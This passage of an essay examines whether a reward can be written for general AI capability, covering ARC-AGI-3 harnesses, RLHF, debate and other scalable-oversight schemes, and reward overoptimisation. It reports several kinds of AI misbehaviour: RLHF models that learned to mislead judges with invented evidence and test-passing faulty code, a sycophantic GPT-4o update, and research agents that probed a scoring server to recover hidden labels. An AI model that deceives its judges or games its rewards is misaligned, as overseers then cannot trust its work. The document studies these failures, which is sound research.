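ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, turns part of this idea into a number. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the foundation had ten people play each game for the first time and took the second-best of them as the human baseline. If that person needed h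 actions to finish a level and the system needed a, the system's score for the level is

min(1, (h/a)²)

If the person took 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores 1 per cent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. A system that takes 5 scores 100 per cent, the same as the person.

A developer could use such a score as a reward for learning ability. In each trial, the system would play a game it had never seen until it worked out how to win. The developer would then adjust the system's learning process so that the next unfamiliar game took fewer actions. This takes much more computation than rewarding a single answer, because each reward comes only after a whole episode of learning. It also uses up games, since a game is no longer new once the system has learned it. A program could generate unlimited new games, but a system trained on them might learn the patterns in that program's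 games and do no better at anything else.

The developer would also have to measure how much the system already knew, which is hard for a model that has read a large part of the public internet. They would have to decide what counts against the system's score, too. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the state of the game, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Finally, they would have to remove the cap, because a system that has matched the baseline earns no more reward for improving. These problems can be overcome for games, where the designers know what counts as winning. For advice or research, Chollet's measure would still need a separate rule for success on each task, and many of those rules don't exist.

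### Two scores for one model on one day

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, beating the previous record of 7.8 per cent by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

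The gap comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both are set to maximum, with Astra scoring 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with the other.

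OpenAI had made the same point in July about its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) blames the model's poor result on a harness that did not retain its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new figure of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8 per cent. That would be almost a fivefold gain, but OpenAI claims only a threefold one, probably because it used the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's official score on those games at 13.3 per cent. If OpenAI did use them, its 38.3 per cent is not comparable with the 7.8 per cent or with Opus 5's score.

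Zeng and colleagues built their own harness, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan its moves. They report a score of about 99 per cent on the public games without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result. They also ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80, and kept the better score. In The Decoder, Chollet says that general-purpose settings open to all customers are fair, while harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not. He has good reason to distinguish them, because in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one.

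A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its harness, the software around it. Using the score as a reward would require keeping the harness constant, and training would then improve the combination. The score doesn't isolate the model's contribution, but the gains are still large. A score of 99.9 per cent means that Astra matched or very nearly matched the second-best of ten newcomers on almost every level. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Developers achieved this without a computable formal measure of general intelligence. It is harder to say whether Astra is better than the best human players, because the cap hides any lead it may have and the baseline comes from people playing for the first time.

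### Benchmark averages as rewards

Developers could avoid the theory by training on the average score across every good benchmark. The first problem is that even an average over a thousand tests gives no weight to anything they don't measure. Legg and Hutter used an analogy with randomness to explain why a fixed set of tests is a poor definition of intelligence. Statisticians check whether a sequence of digits looks random by running a list of tests on it. But someone could construct a sequence that has a regular pattern and still passes every test, so passing the list can't be the definition of randomness.

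The first ARC-AGI test asks for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone and designed around the two-dimensional layout of the puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. By the company's own account, the model solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks. A reward for general capability based on this test would have been high, yet the model scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the next test in the series.

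Many benchmarks also rely on answer keys that people wrote. Training on a wrong key rewards its mistakes, and an essay or diagnosis that improves on the reference answer gets no extra credit. Rewarding agreement with such a key is close to imitation and shares many of its limits. This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI-3, which has no written answers. The game detects whether a level is finished, and its designers can recognise a better solution than their own by counting actions. Only the scoring rule caps scores at human level, and ARC Prize could change that rule.

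Training on a benchmark also makes a high score harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compares its large gain on that benchmark with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only matched two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same kind of game. His test cannot show what Anthropic did, Anthropic has not explained the gain, and ARC Prize attributes it to better reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the score how much of the improvement is general.

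Test designers respond by writing new tests, and ARC-AGI is already in its third generation. New tests work well for measurement, but using them as a reward would require people to keep noticing which abilities the previous tests missed, including abilities that no person has. Where success is easy to recognise, people can write tests they could not pass themselves, as designers of hard games do. Elsewhere, they need to know what a better answer would look like.

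### Whether one number can express a goal

A developer who knew exactly what to ask for would still have to express it as a reward. The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards, which implies that this is always possible. The separate "reward-is-enough" hypothesis is that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence.

Abel and colleagues examined the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend only on the current state and action, or on those and the next state. One simple counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state.

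A courier repeatedly travels between towns A and B, by road or by rail. The customer wants one direction by road and the other by rail, but does not care which. Always leaving A by road earns a total reward of a₁, and always leaving it by rail earns a₂. The corresponding totals for leaving B are b₁ and b₂. The two acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, while the two unacceptable ones, all road and all rail, earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

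Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks also had no Markov reward. The courier's task is easy to fix, though. If the state includes how the courier made the last journey, the customer can give a reward of 1 for every change of transport. That fix adds only a little memory, and general capability would demand much more.

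Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a complete record of observations and actions. Since the world is partly random, the preferences also cover lotteries, in which different histories occur with given probabilities. There are five axioms:

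1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is and whatever the odds.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
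5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify expected utility. They guarantee that every history can be given a utility u such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities are enough to define a kind of reward, in which each step earns the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, and these amounts add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues warn that such a reward may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened, and that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

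The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The courier's customer breaks the fifth axiom. After a journey by road the customer prefers rail, and after a journey by rail the customer prefers road. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference or remove it, but cannot turn it round.

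Some practical goals break the other axioms. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be as helpful as possible while its average harm stays at or below 1. Plan A has helpfulness 1 and harm 0, and plan B has helpfulness 3 and harm 2, so the developer prefers A. If each plan is mixed half and half with an idle plan with zero helpfulness and harm, both mixtures stay within the limit. The mixture containing B is more helpful, 1.5 against 0.5, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

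For general capability, completeness is the most doubtful of the five axioms. It requires a judgement on every pair of results, including a proof against a poem, or a cautious medical research programme against a bold one. The judgement can be indifference, but there must be some view on how the two results compare. Bowling and colleagues give justice and mercy as an example of values that may not be comparable. They do not claim that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and they answer evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of those who pursue it. Someone who rejects completeness for open-ended work can therefore accept the theorem and still deny that a single reward captures the purpose of such work.

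### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write

The theorem guarantees that a reward exists for any goal that satisfies all five axioms. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a complete description of a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, and returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that there is none. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward from the designer's preferences. Both algorithms translate a full account of what the designer wants into numbers, but developers don't have such an account.

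Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so AlphaGo Zero's designers could not have given it a list of perfect policies. They did not need one, because they could state a preference between final results, which the rules of Go sort into wins and losses. For a research strategy or a piece of legal advice, someone would have to compare results that may be years away and may differ in many respects.

A reward can fail to produce the intended behaviour even in a very small world. Abel and colleagues used a textbook problem in which an agent crosses a grid of twelve squares and sometimes slips sideways. One square holds a goal and another a fire, and the usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They wanted policies that were extremely careful near the fire, but the usual reward led the agent to a slightly different policy. A reward from their algorithm produced the careful behaviour, but only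 because they had told the algorithm which policies were acceptable.

A general system also has to work in many environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward for it, even with a perfectly clear idea of the task. The proof concerns Markov rewards, so rewards with memory might avoid the problem, though they would be harder to compute and to learn from.

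Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the usual case in which a designer has the goal and an agent does the learning. The preferences are then over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. For work beyond human level, however, the designer may observe too little. If she can't distinguish a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, a reward built from her preferences must give both the same score, and a system can exploit this by producing proofs that only look correct.

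Universal intelligence has been written down as a reward, but nobody can compute it. A ranking of all possible cancer research programmes by how many lives they would save is coherent, and a reward that matches it exists, but nobody knows enough to write that reward down. The theory does not rule out a usable reward for general capability, so the third premise holds as a statement about present knowledge. Developers still need a reliable way to compare results that no person could have produced.

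## Human judgement as the reward, alone and with AI help

Most developers of language models get a reward for open-ended work by asking people which of two results they prefer. They train a network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce results that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

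### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds. About an hour of such choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although the researchers had no formula for a good backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

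Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, with 40 contractors as the judges:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
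3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction of which answer the judge will choose. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

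P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is about 73 per cent. The loss is the same cross-entropy used in next-word prediction, but the target is the judge's choice instead of the next word. Here it is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

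Judges' random errors do less damage to this method than shared ones because they cancel out over many comparisons, as with the voting chess models. Suppose tired judges pick the better of two answers only 60 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons, the loss is lowest when the better answer scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, so the ranking is still correct. But if 60 per cent of judges prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident, the worse answer scores higher by the same amount, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the ranking.

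The last ingredient is a penalty that keeps the language model close to its imitation-trained starting point. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, gives the final reward as the reward model's score minus λ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The number λ sets the price of moving. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y, the policy with the highest penalised reward on average is

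π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer a probability of 0.5 and a brilliant one 0.001, and the reward model scores the brilliant one a point higher. With λ at 0.1, the odds of the brilliant answer relative to the dull one rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, making it 44 times as likely. With λ at 1, the factor is only 2.7 and the brilliant answer stays rare. A strong penalty therefore mostly limits RLHF to choosing among answers the model could already give, because answers it would almost never give need a very large lead in reward.

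Within that limit the method worked well. The contractors preferred the trained 175-billion-parameter model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and they preferred even a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the trained models invented information about half as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that they matched the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

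### A Go program trained on opinions

In his 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines DeepMind training AlphaGo on human preferences. People choose the Go position they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns from perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and the program learns to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. Karpathy expects that this "would not have led anywhere too interesting", because people may misjudge who will win from a given position, and because the program would soon find odd positions that score highly by accident. This over-optimisation would occur even if the judges were excellent.

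Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the first reason to all expert work. They would rather measure the effects of a proposed treatment or experiment than rely on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates the proposal before anyone has seen its effects. They argue that prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its rater fails to appreciate.

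The history of chess suggests that the ceiling is easier to exceed than this. Deep Blue judged positions with a formula that its engineers, advised by grandmasters, had largely written and tuned by hand. It beat Kasparov because it applied the formula to positions many moves ahead, where the results of a plan were much clearer than on the current board. Programmers never managed to write an equally useful formula for Go, so Karpathy may be right about his own example. But Deep Blue shows that human judgement can support superhuman play when a machine works out the consequences of moves first.

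### What a judge can recognise

Karpathy himself gives the standard reply to the ceiling argument. An average contractor would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several. Leike and colleagues likewise explicitly assume in their 2018 research plan that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and they support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start can require an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this gap, though no one has proved it.

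If the reply is right, the limit on RLHF is the best work a judge can recognise, which may be far better than anything the judge could produce. How much better depends on the task.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, so a beginner could correctly reward the winner of a game between programs that no human can beat. But if the game were stopped at move 20, the beginner couldn't reliably say who was ahead. Karpathy's imagined judges have to answer this harder question.

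A short proof is also much easier to check than to find. In a few minutes, a student can check Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but few students would have found it. The judge can check one line at a time without assessing the whole argument, because the proof is correct if every line follows from earlier ones.

Longer proofs are harder to check reliably. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a referee has a 99.9 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of judging them all correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, assuming mistakes are independent. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check every step by computer, which took until 2014.

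Judging a ten-year plan to reduce unemployment is nearly as hard as writing one. A judge can catch bad arithmetic or a proposal that contradicts itself, so rejecting poor plans is still easier than writing good ones. But to rank two competent plans, the judge has to forecast their effects, which is the same problem the planner faced. Waiting to see what happens would give one result per decade, and only for the plan that was carried out. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons unaided people cannot judge some outcomes. They also note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as producing it, because the judge may have to work it out, although asking for an explanation usually makes judging the easier task again.

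### Answers that persuade the judge

A judge who cannot tell good work from bad may still have strong preferences, and training will teach a model to satisfy them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models had learned, for instance, to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty code that passed the tests people were likely to try.

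Those models were small and the judges had little time, but a similar problem appeared in a commercial product the following year. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Developers have since come to rely on automatic checks for much of their training in mathematics and programming, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward if the check is sound, but they still need a judge for advice or the ten-year plan.

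### Assistants for the judge

One response is to improve the judge. Anthropic calls research on aligning models smarter than people "scalable oversight" (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Most proposals in this field use AI to help with the judging.

Leike and colleagues call their version recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an agent, A₁, with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge. A₁ then helps people judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. In one of their examples, the final agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to reward the agent would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, follow each character's development and check the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they could judge an assistant that does them.

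The scheme depends on dividing the judging into parts that are each easier than the task and together leave nothing out. If no assistant checks whether the novel is dull, the writing agent gets no reward for avoiding dullness. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another look for omissions.

Nobody has built a chain of AI-assisted judgement long enough to show whether errors grow from one level to the next. If each level preserved the correct judgement 95 per cent of the time and nothing repaired the failures, ten levels would preserve it only about 60 per cent of the time. But the chain could continue indefinitely if each level corrected more errors than it introduced.

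OpenAI has tested a single level of AI help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it. Code is a favourable case because a programmer can usually confirm a bug once a critic has pointed it out.

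### Two systems that argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with the reward going to the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

Chess illustrates why an opponent helps. To check without help that a move wins, a judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. With 30 choices a turn for 40 turns, that is about 10⁵⁹ lines of play. In a debate, two debaters take turns naming their best moves, and the judge looks at a single line of 40 moves. If both play perfectly, the result of that line shows whether the original move wins.

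Irving and colleagues proved a formal version of this. A judge who can only do calculations of manageable length can settle the problems in the class NP when shown a proposed solution with no opponent to challenge it. One such problem is finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistake about the final, simple point, so we can conclude little from it about debaters who are merely much better than people.

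In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem for such debaters, which they had noticed in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is false, and nobody knows which one. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but cannot identify the false step, and has to concede that each step is about 99 per cent likely to be right. The judge cannot distinguish this obfuscated argument from a sound one of the same length.

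*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a reply in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The estimator does not have to find the false one. The prover may dispute an estimate, and the debate then continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check. A prover that does not know where its own argument fails cannot tell which estimate to dispute. In the example, the estimator answers 99 per cent for each of the hundred steps. If errors in the steps are independent, the probability that every step is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the argument.

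The researchers prove that an honest debater can win under this protocol with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates for its parts do not overturn the conclusion. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold is unstable. Even if every step is true, giving each a probability of 99 per cent makes the conclusion look unlikely, and each estimate is too close to the truth to dispute easily. The reply works best for claims with several independent lines of support. Nobody knows how many important questions have answers with that kind of support.

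Experiments with debate between models have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), models argued about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a similar benefit with model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Quotations from a hidden text can supply missing information, but they are less useful to a judge who has all the information and lacks the skill to use it.

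*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such help works as the gap in ability grows. The researchers gave overseers and the systems they oversee chess-style ratings, and fitted curves to results from four games. They estimated that when the system is rated 400 points above its overseer, oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate, 14 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10 per cent in finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9 per cent in a war game. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, each vouching for the next, and they fall further at larger gaps. The games are simple and the models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between tasks.

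### Weak supervisors and strong students

A strong model may also need less from its judge than these schemes assume. If it already has a good idea of what a correct answer is, imperfect labels may be enough to indicate what the developer wants. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included, and measured the performance gap recovered:

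PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, then PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

On standard language tasks, students regularly outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4, supervised by a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance when a term in its training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The results were much worse for reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The student typically recovered about a tenth of the gap on this task, which in the example would take it from 60 to 62 per cent. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors might be easier to copy than a small model's,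 because large models have read so much human text.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research the same problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 80, a PGR of 0.23 would put the student at 64.6 per cent, and 0.97 would put it at 79.4.

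The agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and learn how well these matched the correct labels, which would not be possible in the intended use. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance. The best method carried over to datasets for mathematics and programming, which is some evidence that the gain was real. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, within the range of chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew.

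PGR depends on correct labels, which are needed to calculate the ceiling. For tasks that people cannot judge, no one can measure how much of the gap a method has recovered. Developers would have to trust that a method proven on checkable tasks also works on these tasks.

### Automated alignment researchers

The broader effort to have AI systems do alignment research also depends on a score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, made-up claims and reward hacking.

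Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models for about 30 minutes at a time. On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they could not neglect any benchmark. For example, a method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten faults, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

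Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception it closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. A check on general ability ruled out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, though each fall was within the margin of error.

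In the most relevant test for a human judge facing a superior system, a model trained a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to train an early version of Opus 4.8 to a score of 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is an impressive result for so little work, but the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, so the test gives little information about supervision across a wide gap.

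People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, but once they had turned their judgement into a score, the agents were better than people at raising that score. The paper version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Its conclusion applies only to failures that someone already knows how to measure. A reward for general capability would also have to cover failures that no one yet knows how to measure.

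*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains what could go wrong there, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many judgements that are hard to supervise, such as whether the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient. If agents and people share a blind spot, the research may look convincing but contain an error that neither notices. The developers would then deploy a misaligned system, believing they had aligned it. Chen and colleagues found deliberate cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score. They could look for cheating because they knew which shortcuts broke the rules.

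### Agents that learn mainly from reward

Byrnes doubts that any of this will carry over to the systems he expects in future, which would get their abilities from reinforcement learning and keep learning as they work. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that RLHF works on language models because imitation supplies the abilities and most of the good behaviour, so only a little optimisation is needed to select the more helpful part of what the model has learned. By his rough guess, a model might solve a difficult proof 0.1 per cent of the time after imitation, 1 per cent after RLHF and 30 per cent after training on automatically checked answers. An agent that learned everything from reward would need strong optimisation from the start. If that reward were human approval, Byrnes expects the agent would learn to avoid getting caught misbehaving, because this would earn the same reward as behaving well.

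He has three further objections to using AI systems as overseers:

1. The chain needs a trustworthy first link. Byrnes trusts present language models well enough but thinks they are too weak to make a large difference, and he knows of no way to make even a weak agent of the new kind trustworthy.
2. Overseeing may corrupt the overseer. To follow a stronger agent's new ideas, the weaker one has to learn them too, and the same ideas may change its goals.
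3. Spot checks may not save any work. If an agent has spent six months building a company, each decision rests on what it has learned in that time. An overseer who looks at one decision would have to learn much of the same material first.

The first objection depends on Byrnes's forecast about how developers will build advanced AI. Today's reasoning models started from imitation, and many of their skills and habits still come from it. But Byrnes says that language models will become less trustworthy as training on results grows relative to imitation, so the objection could matter even if his forecast is only partly right. The second objection is a conjecture that nobody has tested on the kind of agent he describes.

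The third objection applies to any judge, human or artificial, and how serious it is depends on where an agent stores what it has learned. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study began each attempt in a fresh session, with a written file of what they had already tried. They also had to describe every method in a short paper before they saw its results, and a second model checked the paper against the code. An overseer could read all of this. If an agent instead stored six months of experience as changes to its own parameters, the overseer would have no such record and would have to judge the decision almost from scratch.

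## Why a nearly right reward fails under strong optimisation

Some errors will remain in the reward however many assistants help a judge. The fourth premise is that training that optimises hard enough turns even small errors into failure. The general version of this idea is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

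The law doesn't specify how much a measure can be optimised before it fails, or how much good it does before then, and the fourth premise depends on both.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score selects for both quality and errors that raise the score, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, error accounts for half of the winner's lead on average. An answer that scores four points above the mean can then be expected to be two points better than the mean answer.

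Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that errors of this kind cannot make true quality fall as the score rises. They only make the gain in quality smaller than the score indicates. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among high-scoring answers than among ordinary ones.

A nearly right reward can fail because of rare but very large errors. Suppose a reward model scores 99.99 per cent of answers correctly, but one in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model score it above all the others. A developer who picks the best of 10 answers will select a wrongly scored one about once in a thousand tries. With the same reward model, a developer who picks the best of 60,000 will select one more than 99 per cent of the time.

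The reward model's errors also grow as answers become less like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and training then makes answers longer well after the extra words stop helping. The link between length and quality may also have been indirect, because informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information.

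A nearly right reward is a bigger problem for a system meant to surpass people than for one meant to match them. Human data contains no answers better than the best human work, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Developers can ask people to judge these answers, but their judgements are least reliable where the work is hardest to assess.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each of the smaller models and recorded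 how the gold reward changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, the distance is

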